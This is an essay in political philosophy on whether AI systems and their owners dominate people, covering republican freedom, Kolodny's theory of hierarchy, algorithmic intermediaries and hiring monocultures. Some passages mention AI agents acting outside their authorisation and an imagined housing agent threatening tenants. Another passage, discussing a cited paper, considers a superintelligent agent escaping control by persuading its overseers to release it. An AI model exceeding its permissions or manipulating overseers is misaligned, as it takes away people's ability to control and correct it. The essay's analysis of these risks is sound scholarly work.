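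Pettit responds by distinguishing powers that someone already has from powers that someone might acquire. If an agent already has an uncontrolled power to interfere, the people subject to it are unfree even if the agent may never use it. If nobody has the power yet, republicans should consider how likely it is that someone will get it. The general already has his missiles, so the low probability of a launch doesn't make the people he could attack free. The probability of a coup, however, matters until somebody has the means to carry it out. This gives republicans a reply to the worry that someone might seize the state, but Kramer can fairly point out that they now rely on probability too.

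Software makes it harder to draw Pettit's line between having a power and being able to acquire it. Strictly speaking, a company has the power to close drivers' accounts only once it has a working button for doing so, but drivers have little reason to feel much safer if the company could add that button in an afternoon.

### When nobody can estimate the risk

Laborde argues that probability matters only in some cases. A slave owner can count on the courts, other masters and social custom to back him, so his will is "robustly empowered", and how likely he is to use his power makes no difference. An opportunistic mugger in a well-policed city has no such backing and dominates nobody. Other cases fall in between. A police officer who wants to terrorise a young black man may or may not find colleagues who will cover up for him, and the young man is unfree in proportion to the probability that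 the officer will find them. For Laborde, that probability depends on what the young man is warranted in believing from his position.

She is writing about race and gender, but the distinction also applies to the two platforms. If contract law lets A close accounts at will, a manager who dislikes a critic can close her account without anyone's help, and according to Laborde she is not free just because he is good-natured. A manager at B would need a hearing panel willing to go along with him, so how free B's drivers are would depend on how likely he is to find one.

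In the invented figures, A's critics faced a 30% risk, but a real driver would have to estimate the risk from very little evidence. Suppose only three drivers have ever criticised the company, and all three kept their accounts. If the true risk were 30%, this would still happen about a third of the time, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. It would take nine critics, all keeping their accounts, for the probability of that result to fall below one in twenty. Drivers who fear for their accounts are unlikely to criticise the company, so they are unlikely to get the evidence that might reassure them. And if the company never explains a closure, outsiders can't tell which closures were punishments for criticism.

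On Carter's view, this ignorance doesn't affect how free she is, because her freedom depends on what the company would do if she spoke. A hidden trigger in the software therefore restricts her as much as an open threat. An empty threat doesn't restrict her at all, even if it frightens her into silence, whereas Pettit counts any credible threat as interference. Carter's position is consistent, but it is hard to apply to an opaque system. A regulator comparing A with B may see only the overall closure rates, which favour A.

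Auditors with access to the software could do better by feeding it pairs of made-up records that differ only in whether the driver has criticised the company, and counting how often the criticism pushes a score over the cut-off. That would give a reasonable estimate for the current model, but not for accounts that a manager closes by hand. The estimate might also be out of date within a week, because the company can retrain the model or move the cut-off.

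A regulator can find out who can close an account, on what grounds, and who can overrule the decision more easily than she can estimate how likely a closure is. Most of this is in contracts, staff permissions and the appeal procedure. So even someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer about what freedom is has reason to treat uncontrolled power as a warning sign when the risk is unknown, especially since Kramer recommends limiting such power. But too many services can close a customer's account at will for a regulator to investigate them all, so she would have to start where people have the most to lose and where interference seems most likely. The basic liberties that republicans single out can help her judge what people have to lose, but to judge how likely interference is, she would need the kind of evidence that Carter and Kramer care about.

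## Unequal standing as a rival account of the wrong

Republicans and defenders of non-interference disagree about when power makes people unfree, but both treat the complaint against it as one about freedom. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the complaint is about rank. On his view, people mind having a master because it puts another human being above them. If he is right, the question about an AI system is whether it places some people above others, which it may not always do.

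### The claim against inferiority

Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a short summary of his 2023 book of the same name, argues that fair shares and natural rights can't account for many familiar political ideas. His main example is the belief that a state's power needs some special justification. If a state treated everyone fairly and used force only where force was justified, nobody in it could complain of missing out on a benefit or of a violated right, but most people would still think that its power over them needed justifying. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, calls what remains a "stubborn residue" and conjectures that it is a claim against being inferior to another natural individual. In the book, he writes that a state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and those people have enormous power over everyone else.

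One person can be another's inferior in power, in authority (power that people obey out of habit) or in regard, which covers things like respect and courtesy. But a difference of this kind isn't enough by itself. As Pettit sets out Kolodny's view, subordination has four further conditions:

1. The parties interact in a genuine relationship.
2. The relationship ranks one of them above the other.
3. Both are natural persons. Kolodny thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body.
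4. Somebody takes up the difference. The stronger party exercises his power or endorses having it, or the weaker party submits, for instance by feeling afraid of him or grateful for his restraint.

Even then, the relationship may be harmless. Flight attendants give orders, but only on the plane and only about a few things. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls such limits "tempering factors". Some reduce the inequality by keeping it brief, narrow or easy to escape. Others make it less personal. Under Impersonal Justification, the power serves reasons that anyone would have, such as the public interest, at least as well as any alternative. Under Least Discretion, its holder exercises no more discretion than those reasons call for.

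Kolodny now thinks that power above a certain level must meet both of these conditions. Power above a higher level, which at least the top of the state reaches, must also meet Equal Influence, which requires that everyone subject to the power have the same opportunity to influence its use. He added the two levels in reply to Giulia Bistagnino, who worried that his theory might approve of a benevolent but undemocratic regime.

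In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) admires Kolodny's book but complains that it never explains why inferiority is bad. Claims to a better life rest on an interest in flourishing, and Kolodny names no comparable interest behind claims against inferiority. It is also unclear why being under someone's power and receiving less respect than others should be the same kind of wrong. Kolodny's main defence is that without claims against inferiority, people would have to give up many firm political convictions. Sharp calls this argument powerful, but a sceptic could give up the convictions rather than accept the claims. Republicans are somewhat better placed here, because they can point to the important choices that a dominated person stands to lose.

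### Kolodny against the republicans

Kolodny thinks republicans started from the right examples but misread them. He argues that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to a person rather than mere exposure to a will. He also thinks republicans worry too much about what might happen in some other possible world, and count too many things as wills that can dominate. Together, he argues, these two mistakes lead to Simpson's conclusion that nobody can escape domination. In his 2025 replies, Kolodny adds that concern with domination is an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection from invasion and an objection to hierarchy. He thinks Dorothea Gädeke's structural version of republicanism is really a theory of hierarchy.

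Pettit answered the book in the draft of *Domination and Subordination* that he presented at New York University in September 2026. He says that a master is by definition someone with power over others, and that the master ranks above them only because they know about that power. He answers the charge about other possible worlds with his distinction between having a power and being able to acquire one.

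Pettit's answer about groups is close to Ingham and Lovett's distinction between teams and multitudes. In his view, racists in a café dominate a newcomer only if each racist knows that the others would back him up. Kolodny objects that such support is likely to become known. Pettit agrees but concludes only that domination is likely to follow.

Kolodny also argues that if citizens can restrain their state, they can dominate any individual by lifting the restraint and letting the state act against him. Pettit replies that people can have a shared plan for checking a government without having one for ceasing to check it. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. Pettit's reply seems right about a public that acts only through elections and courts, though it depends on nobody organising the public for something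 worse.

### What each ideal asks of the state

Pettit draws three contrasts between domination and subordination. Domination always involves a power to interfere, but a person can also be subordinate because she has less status than someone else or less influence over third parties. A person can be dominated without knowing it, whereas subordination requires that she in some way register her position. Finally, republicans object most to domination when it threatens basic liberties, while Kolodny objects to inequalities of rank when nothing tempers them.

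These differences affect what the law has to do. For republicans, laws on marriage, employment and companies protect people simply by restraining the powerful, much as antibodies protect someone who doesn't know she has them. Some people also need welfare support so that others can't exploit their poverty. Pettit thinks law is neither necessary nor sufficient to overcome subordination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination were the only problem, Torvald's complete goodwill towards her would be enough to solve it. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, and might even be to blame if she didn't.

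Pettit seems to overstate this. On Kolodny's conditions, exercise, endorsement and submission are each enough for subordination. Nora therefore remains subordinate if she still feels grateful for Torvald's goodwill, or if he goes on using his power despite her defiance. Both of them would have to change to end her subordination. But Pettit is right that they could do so without changing the law, and a republican would still object to the law.

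The state itself is a danger on both views. Kolodny would have officials meet the tempering conditions, including Equal Influence. Pettit asks whether citizens would force these conditions on officials or officials would simply choose to respect them. Some of Kolodny's remarks suggest it would be enough for officials to choose to respect them. Republicans want citizens to be able to stop the state from trapping them inside its borders, singling people out, or making whatever laws it likes. Pettit judges success by the tough-luck test. Someone who hates the decision to build a prison near her home should have good reason to think she was unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will or indifference. Citizens must share equally in a system of control that gives them this assurance.

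### The people behind the software

Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superior, which rules out both a machine and the company that runs it. The company's owners, executives and engineers can be superiors if they control what the machine does to people. The restriction to natural persons is easier to accept for companies than for machines, because an AI system that talks to people, gives them orders and receives their thanks is much easier to look up to than a corporation. Kolodny defends the restriction mainly by saying that it is plausible in itself.

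*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) explains how software gives some people power over others. It focuses on algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social media, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. A program that only advises a judge about bail is not an intermediary. The designers and operators of intermediaries gain power over users because they can promote, hide or ban them. Intermediaries also change the power that users have over one another and, over time, the wider social structure. For example, a platform might let scattered bigots discover how many others would support them, and the same discovery turns the customers in Pettit's café example into a group that can dominate.

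Algorithmic intermediaries can affect millions of people while remaining under someone's control. A human go-between, like Iago in *Othello*, can adapt his manipulations to each person but can deal with only a few people. A language shapes what millions of people can say to one another, but nobody can change it at will. Lazar's example of an algorithmic intermediary is Facebook's News Feed, which Mark Zuckerberg decided to alter, changing what an enormous number of people saw. On Kolodny's view, this could make Zuckerberg their superior, if such a distant connection counts as a genuine relationship.

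Lazar thinks this power puts three values at stake:

- negative liberty, which he understands as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it
- relational equality
- collective self-determination, a community's ability to shape the terms on which its members live together

He sets republican liberty aside because he thinks nobody can or should eliminate every possibility of interference. He also thinks non-domination combines concerns that are clearer when kept separate, an objection close to Kolodny's.

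But Lazar doesn't want to abolish algorithmic power, since users need protection from one another and the intermediaries are well placed to provide it. He asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they have the right to hold it. Good ends aren't enough if users can't check and challenge decisions. Even with good procedures, the right to govern has to come from the community through democratic authorisation. Lazar grants that the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the platform's content decisions, often decides reasonably and by impeccable procedures, but he thinks it lacks authority because the company set it up unilaterally. He similarly objects that when AI companies train chatbots to follow good values, they at best improve what the systems do, while still deciding alone what counts as safe.

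### A kind administrator

Suppose a city hands its housing office to an AI system, which allocates flats, sets rents and orders evictions. It is courteous and makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. Tenants can't appeal, and nobody they elect can change how it works. The founder of the company that built it can rewrite its instructions whenever she likes, though she never has.

A republican would see this as another case of the benevolent master. Kolodny can object too, but only to the founder. Her power is lasting and hard to escape, and it concerns people's homes. Her power probably fails Impersonal Justification, because the city could presumably have the same service without giving one private person control of it. If her power is great enough, the tenants must also have equal influence over its use. Lazar would add that she has no right to govern them, however well the system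 performs.

Kolodny's theory has more trouble if the tenants have never heard of the person in control. They can't fear her or feel grateful to her, and as Pettit reads Kolodny, even using her power subordinates them only if they notice it. She could then avoid subordinating anyone by staying out of sight. That is a serious weakness in a theory of algorithmic power, much of which is invisible to the people under it. Dividing her control among 500 employees would also weaken the complaint, and Sharp suggests dividing state power among many officials so that each has less of it. But a tenant gains little from having no single employee far above her if the company can still evict her, and a republican can object to the company itself.

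Suppose the founder locks the system so that no human being can alter or override it, and then dies. Kolodny holds that power is less objectionable the further it is from being the power of another natural person. The locked system's power no longer belongs to any natural person, so the tenants have no superior to complain about. Some tenants could still become inferior to others if the system showed them less regard. Kolodny gives the example of announcing harsher penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, which would be an insult even if both penalties deterred equally well. If the system treats everyone with equal respect, the tenants lose that complaint too. Someone could even recommend the system as a cure for hierarchy, since no tenant has to flatter an official.

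Republicans can still object, but only if the system is an agent that knows what it can do, which is disputed. The system's kindness gives an unlucky tenant good reason to think that nobody wished her harm. But the system fails Pettit's tough-luck test because the tenants have no share in controlling it.

They do seem to have a complaint. Suppose they all agree that families with children should come first, but the system continues to favour whoever has waited longest. Nobody outranks them, but they can't control how their housing is allocated. Kolodny could accept that they have a complaint, since Pettit reports that he allows that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable even without a superior. His claim against inferiority doesn't explain the complaint, but Lazar's collective self-determination does. Lazar says that even if algorithms with no living designers governed people,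 we would still need to ask whether the algorithms had a right to govern.

Another relational egalitarian argument doesn't depend on there being a superior. In *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book, Wilson (2024) argues that people need assurance that others won't try to subordinate them, and that they get it by building relationships as equals. If sharing power is an important part of those relationships, as Wilson suggests it may be, tenants who never decide anything together lack something that a considerate administrator can't give them. The loss might be small if the system ran only the housing office, because tenants could still run their schools and parks together. It would be much greater if the system governed everything, as a superintelligence might.

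## Whether an AI system can itself dominate

The tenants of the locked housing system have a republican complaint only if the system itself dominates them, since its founder is dead and nobody else can change it. Most republicans hold that only an agent can dominate. On that view, the tenants' complaint depends on whether software can be an agent of the right kind. The answer also matters to people subject to software that still has an owner, because it affects whether controlling the owner is enough to protect them.

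### Why republicans require an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as a social complaint, meaning a complaint against other people, so weather and disease dominate only in a metaphorical sense. A flood can close a road as completely as a soldier can, but only the soldier can choose to open it for people who please him. On Frank Lovett's version of this social requirement, a dominator must have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires.

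In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) find in Pettit's earlier work two conditions that a dominator must meet. It must be an agent rather than a system, so the pressures of a capitalist economy don't by themselves dominate anyone. It must also be able to interfere intentionally, which rules out nature and chance. The second condition also excludes harm that agents cause by accident, as when a sleepwalker knocks over his neighbour's bicycle.

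A dominator must also be aware of its power. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes a material power of interfering from a power of interference. Suppose a landlord buys a building without knowing that its electronic locks would let him use his phone to lock the tenants out. He has only the material power, so he doesn't yet dominate the tenants.

Kolodny objects that republicans normally demand an external constraint, and the landlord's ignorance is hardly one. Pettit considers this irrelevant, presumably because the landlord has no power yet for anything to constrain. His position is consistent, but it gives owners a reason not to find out what their products can do. The knowledge condition also needs a rule about whose knowledge counts when a company's engineers know what its software can do and its directors don't.

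### Three positions on software

One position is that software has no will, so only the people behind it can dominate. Maas (2025) develops a view of this kind in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, using the example of a bank that assesses loan applications with a learned model. An applicant depends on the bank for approval, which gives the bank power over her. She depends on both the bank and the developers through the system, because they decide how it works. No single programmer has much of this power, but Maas argues that the developers and the bank have it together.

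This is convincing about the bank but less so about everyone else who helped build the system. As Maas notes, credit-scoring software often includes open-source code by programmers who don't work for the bank. A volunteer who wrote some of it years ago can't refuse anyone a loan. He and the bank aren't a team in Ingham and Lovett's sense, since neither expects the other to join in interfering with applicants. The bank doesn't need his support, because it is an organised body that can change the system or stop using it.

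Sparks and Jayaram also hold that automated systems have no will, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. If an official's discretion puts people at her mercy, replacing her with a system that can't dominate should make them freer. They accept that this doesn't work when a bank's customers can't contest its algorithm, because the algorithm then transmits the bankers' will. So they disagree with Maas less than it first appears, because on both views what matters is who sets the rules and who can challenge them.

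Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes a third position, that a sufficiently capable AI could itself dominate people, even if it treated them as well as a kind owner treats a pet. He also raises a difficulty for this view, that it is unclear whether an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to harm anyone would still be an agent.

### What makes something an agent

Pettit's definition of an agent is fairly undemanding. A system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some effect as its surroundings change, guided by its representations of those surroundings. Some agents make plans, like a local council that works out how to reduce whatever dangers arise in its area. Others only follow plans they are given, like the life-savers the council hires, who have one response for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer drifting towards rocks. In earlier work with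 Lovett, Pettit denied that a team like the life-savers had a will. He now sets that restriction aside and says the life-savers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. This makes it easier for fairly inflexible software to count as an agent that can dominate.

Republicans already accept that some artificial agents can dominate, namely companies and states. List and Pettit argued in 2011 that a group becomes an agent when its members are organised to act on shared beliefs and intentions.

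In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) compares such groups with AI systems. A corporation is an artificial agent whose hardware is people instead of electronics, and economists routinely explain its actions as choices between options. So republicans can't deny that software could dominate merely because it is artificial. But a company includes people who know what it can do and can understand a complaint, whereas software would need those capacities itself.

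List defines free will as acting on goals and beliefs, having alternatives to choose from, and controlling the resulting actions. He attributes it to a system only if nobody can adequately explain the system's behaviour without it. An engineer can explain a thermostat's behaviour just as well by treating it as a mechanical device as by saying it "chooses" when to turn on the heating. List says much the same about a chess computer.

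List answers the objection that every program has a mechanical explanation by arguing that a lower-level explanation can be true without being the best one. When he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, his intention explains the movement better than the exact state of his neurons does, because he wouldn't have raised his arm without the intention but would still have raised it if a few neurons had fired differently. If a system's goals make the same kind of difference to what it does, it doesn't matter that the underlying program is deterministic.

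An agent's choice can also be predictable. List's friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it, so an AI that predictably leaves people alone could be an agent too. Sparrow's case is harder, because his AI can't even want to interfere. But someone whose severe phobia stops him from picking up a spider is still an agent, and an AI with one fixed incapacity could presumably be an agent in everything else it did. Republicans would then need to ask whether the incapacity was reliable enough to remove the AI's power.

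Agency may also come in degrees. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, measures it along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states in many different situations
- autonomy, or acting without a prompt and learning from the world
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning over longer periods
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

A system with no goals is not an agent. Dung puts a pocket calculator in this group but, unlike List, counts a chess engine as a minimal agent, because assuming that the engine wants to capture the queen helps a human player. The other dimensions can vary independently, so one system may plan better than another but have less effect on the world. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition. Dung thinks that beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them would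 be enough for intentionality.

Efficacy in this sense differs from power over people. According to Dung, a language model that only produces text has no efficacy, because a human has to act on its output. But a bedridden tyrant also depends on officials to carry out his orders, and he dominates his subjects as long as those officials obey him. If officials always follow a chatbot's recommendations, the chatbot may affect more people's choices than a robot that can open doors.

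### A scoring rule, a recommender and an AI agent

These accounts suggest a checklist: goals, representation of options, control over outcomes, awareness of power and responsiveness to reasons. The table applies it to the credit bureau's fixed formula, a recommender that picks videos to maximise viewing time, and an AI agent of the kind available in 2026. In the agent's case, which is invented, a housing office has given it several days' work on unpaid rent. It can read files, write to tenants and suspend their accounts.

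| | Fixed scoring rule | Recommender system | AI agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | None | Minimal: more viewing time | Yes, mostly from its instructions |
| Representation of options | None | Videos and the likely response to each | Different courses of action and their likely results |
| Control over outcomes | Only through the consequence that staff attach to a score | Over what each viewer sees first | Considerable, within its permissions and sometimes beyond them |
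| Awareness of power | None | None | Possible, but hard to establish |
| Responsiveness to reasons | None | Responds to data but not to arguments | Often changes its plan after an objection; may not reflect on its reasons |

The scoring rule clearly can't dominate anyone, though its owner can. The recommender is a harder case. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican freedom because they can influence people's thoughts and behaviour subconsciously, and users have little power over them. That is a good reason to object to the company's power. But the recommender only has to represent videos and viewers' likely responses, not the fact that it could steer a viewer or leave her alone, so it lacks the awareness that Pettit requires. The company dominates viewers if it knows what the recommender can do to them. If it has deliberately avoided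 finding out, it is wrongly excused under the awareness condition.

For the AI agent, awareness is the hardest item to settle. Auditors could run it many times on made-up files and tell it in half of the runs that it may suspend accounts. If it threatens tenants with suspension only in those runs, its representation of its own power affects what it does. If the pattern disappears when the auditors reword the instructions, they have less reason to attribute a stable belief to it. Critics of language models often point to this kind of inconsistency. List treats whether a system has stable beliefs as a largely empirical question.

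Many systems also do nothing until someone gives them a task. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only suspended. A sleeping master still dominates his slaves, so inactivity alone doesn't rule out domination. But if a manager has to start a system every morning and can decide not to, the system has its power only with her permission.

Even an AI agent that met every condition wouldn't necessarily replace its owner as the dominator. If the council lets its life-savers turn away anyone they like, the life-savers have arbitrary power over bathers, and so does the council if it can overrule them at will. Tenants could likewise be subject both to the agent, where the housing office leaves decisions to it, and to the office.

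### What depends on the answer

Someone who has lost a loan or a home can reasonably ask for a justification. If a scoring rule made the decision, the rule's owner owes her that justification, because a rule can't owe anything. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but that doesn't make it answerable. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, and that some animals may have free will without that capacity.

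Animals raise a problem for the republican requirement too. A guard dog has goals, and it may well register that it can frighten the postman. Most people would say that its owner has power over the postman, not that the dog dominates him. One explanation is that a dominator must be able to understand a demand for justification, even if he ignores every one, as a slave-owner may. On that view, an AI agent would need some grasp of reasons to dominate anyone. Without this extra requirement, an AI agent could dominate people who had only its owner to complain to.

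It can also be hard to decide whom to blame. Maas draws on Andreas Matthias's work on responsibility gaps, which arise when a system that learns behaves in ways nobody can fairly be blamed for. Calling the system an agent doesn't close the gap if the system can't bear responsibility, and doing so may give the company an excuse. Republicans can avoid part of this problem because domination is a standing power. Tenants don't have to trace a wrongful suspension to a particular engineer before objecting that the office can give the agent this permission without consulting them.

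If software can't dominate, controlling the people who can change or withdraw it is enough. If it can, tenants need control over the office, and the office needs control over the agent. AI agents acted outside their authorisation several times in 2026, so telling an agent not to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't. But a breach that developers can detect and stop falls far short of lasting power over anyone.

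*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that institutional controls would not be enough to keep a superintelligent agent in check. Legislators can restrain an independent central bank partly because they can change its mandate, and sometimes do. A legal right to override a far more capable agent would be worth little if nobody could exercise it in practice. The usual republican remedy of reforming the institution "loses its target", because the agent's power comes from the gap in capability.

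That conclusion doesn't follow from the gap alone, since a brilliant prisoner may still be at the mercy of less intelligent guards. The conclusion becomes more plausible if the agent can persuade the people confining it to release it, or if a city depends on it so heavily that officials can't realistically switch it off.

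## Domination with no identifiable master

Suppose ten employers each use software to screen applicants, and all ten reject the same woman. No single employer could have kept her out of work, and none meant to. A republican who looks for an agent with the power to interfere at will, whether human or artificial, finds only ten employers who each had power over one job. Some republicans think social structures can dominate people even when those people have no master. Others, including Pettit, think structures only put some agents in a position to dominate others.

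### A mugger in the park

Dorothea Gädeke's main example in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* is a man who points a gun at someone in a park and demands her valuables. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke thinks the case leaves republicans with a dilemma. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone he knows he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is aiming at, domination becomes a kind of interference, and the theory loses what made it distinctive.

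She solves this by asking what the mugger's power depends on. In a society that punishes muggers whoever their victims are, he needs luck, such as a lack of witnesses in the park, so he endangers everyone there but dominates nobody. In a sexist society where men can mug women without punishment, the same gun gives him robust power over women, because he would get away with it even if witnesses turned up. He then dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, since the police would arrest him for robbing a man.

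For Gädeke, then, domination always involves systematically unequal standing and requires more than two people. Everyone who shrugs off the muggings helps sustain the mugger's power. She calls these people peripheral agents and doesn't count them as dominators.

Gädeke also thinks a woman in this society is dominated even if she lives and works only with other women and no man is in a position to interfere with her. Under the society's norms, her refusals still don't count, and she can't challenge those norms. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination. In his view, laws and customs "facilitate" domination, but a husband, an employer or some other agent has to carry it out.

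Frank Lovett defends the agent-based view by imagining an island whose few slave-owners repent and sail away. The former slaves may go hungry, but nobody dominates them any more. That seems right, and Gädeke could agree if nobody who remains upholds the norms of slavery, because she holds that a system has no power apart from the people acting within it. The case is harder if other free people stay behind and still refuse to accept a former slave's word against their own. Both Gädeke and Pettit would want these customs to change, but Gädeke would say that the former slaves are systemically dominated until they do, whereas Pettit would say only that they are in danger of acquiring new masters.

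### Shared digital infrastructure

A company that owns a platform is easy to identify, but Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* argues that its arbitrary power goes beyond its direct dealings with users. Platforms also shape the social, economic and technological structures of the digital world. Hoeksema draws on radical republicanism, which emphasises structures such as labour markets that make propertyless people dependent on employers in general.

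Many digital services become more useful to each person as others join, so investors accept years of losses while a platform grows. The winner may then control facilities that rivals and governments need. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, many European governments relied on infrastructure from Google and Apple for their contact-tracing apps. Hoeksema also takes up Michael Thompson's idea of constitutive domination, in which a powerful group shapes the norms that other people take for granted. Someone who has clicked "accept" on thousands of consent notices may stop thinking that anyone could change the terms.

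Pettit could accept most of this and still say that the companies are the ones dominating users. Hoeksema wants to supplement the standard view rather than replace it, so the two differ mainly on what to tackle first. If a regulator broke up one platform but left these economic conditions alone, another company might well take its place and dominate users instead.

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, applies the idea to AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, which people need to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who can't get treatment, for example, may be unable to take a job. Maas traces the power of those who build and run the systems to gaps in the law that leave citizens unable to make anyone listen. Explanations alone wouldn't fill those gaps, just as publishing the credit bureau's formula gave applicants no control over it. This diagnosis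 combines the two views because agents hold the power and a legal structure leaves it unchecked.

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) draw a more general distinction between interactional and structural criticism. Interactional criticism concerns what agents do to one another. It rests on "self-authenticating" claims, which are enough by themselves to give other people duties. Structural criticism concerns the combined effects of these interactions, including who ends up with power and knowledge.

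Benn and Lazar illustrate the difference with personal data. Suppose a company learns from many users' records that certain music, podcast and browsing habits correlate with a particular sexuality, and then infers one user's sexuality from her habits. She might object that the data about her listening is hers alone. Benn and Lazar doubt this, because the service helped to produce the data and the inference also depends on data about many other people. She can still object to a company's knowing so much about a whole population, but this is a structural criticism. No individual has a claim to a particular distribution of knowledge, so people have to decide together which one they want, whereas a slave has a claim to freedom whether or not anyone else supports it.

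Structural criticism can also appeal to individual claims if a structure ends up violating them. The woman with ten rejections, for example, may have no claim to any particular job, but she may well have a claim not to be shut out of work altogether.

### One model, many employers

Suppose each of the ten employers rejects half of its applicants. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject a given applicant is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same scoring model with the same cut-off, the first result settles the other nine, and the probability is 50%. If $m$ employers share a model and the rest decide independently, the applicant gets $11-m$ separate verdicts, so

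$$P(\text{all ten reject}) = 0.5^{\,11-m}.$$

| Employers using the shared model | Separate verdicts | Rejected by all ten, out of 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 10 |
| 5 | 6 | about 156 |
| 8 | 3 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 |

In every row, each employer rejects half its applicants, and applicants receive five acceptances on average. A regulator who inspected one employer at a time would notice no difference between the rows. But when all ten employers share the model, half the applicants get ten acceptances and the other half get none. The successful half benefit, since employers have to compete for them.

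The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that decisions which are harmless in isolation can become seriously objectionable on this scale. By "arbitrary" they mean badly suited to the decision-maker's own aims, not uncontrolled. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense, but they think he usually wrongs nobody. He would wrong applicants if he broke a promise to them or discriminated by race, but he doesn't owe it to them to pursue his own interests efficiently. But if employers across a whole sector adopted the rule, the people it excluded would lose a large share of their opportunities. A loss that serious needs a justification, which the shoelace rule can't provide because it doesn't even help employers. If a rule did help them, that would be some justification, but perhaps not enough.

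Machine learning can easily produce such rules, because a model may pick up an accidental pattern in its training records. If the few graduates of one college in those records happened to be poor employees, the model may reject every graduate of that college. Buying from different vendors won't necessarily help if they trained their models on similar data. A model can also pass the standard tests of fairness between groups while repeatedly misjudging the same individuals.

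### How often models agree on a rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Most of the games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so different models often judged her on the same results.

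On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every model had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because people who apply often may choose stricter employers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and applicants were still rejected everywhere they applied significantly more often than the baseline predicted.

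They also reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. Shared rejections there were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. The contrast suggests that sharing a vendor matters, though the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks instead of screening results.

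Applicants could usually avoid total rejection by applying more widely. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models assess 939 applicants, 52 models recommended even the least successful person. But if people stuck to positions connected to the ones they had already tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation also meant only that a recruiter would see the application.

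*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten providers on invented applicants. The models chose between pairs of applicants for each of 76 occupations, and one applicant's name and graduation year varied to suggest a different race, gender or age. The study counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. The models would have excluded about 1% of applicants if their preferences had been independent and evenly split. The base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, excluded 5.6%, and the fully trained versions excluded 17.3%.

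Most of this increase probably came from agreement about applicants' qualifications, which employers may welcome. The correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377 on average when race, gender and age were averaged out, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. Even so, the fully trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full CVs, so rates in real hiring could be quite different.

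*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make strongly correlated mistakes. Agreement between models therefore isn't always a sign of good judgement, and ten rejections may be much weaker evidence against an applicant than they seem.

### Bad luck, injustice or domination

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the woman with ten rejections is dominated, because nobody had her at their mercy. On this view, she has suffered an injustice if the models were biased, and may just have been unlucky if they weren't.

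This is unconvincing if one vendor supplies all ten employers, because the vendor then has the same kind of power as the credit bureau's owner. The pymetrics records contain 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company.

The objection is stronger if the employers use ten vendors that happened to train on similar data. Nobody could then have shut her out of all ten jobs, and the employers had no joint plan to do it, so they are what Ingham and Lovett call a mere multitude. Pettit can still reply that the structure facilitates domination, as he says structures do. If she already has a job and knows that everyone else will reject her, she depends on keeping it, so her present boss has more power over her than before.

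But this doesn't help a woman who has no job and therefore no boss. Gädeke's account can include her if her exclusion reflects unequal standing, as an older applicant's may well do. The people who build, buy and rely on the models would be Gädeke's peripheral agents, because they help to maintain a practice that counts age against her and in which she has no say.

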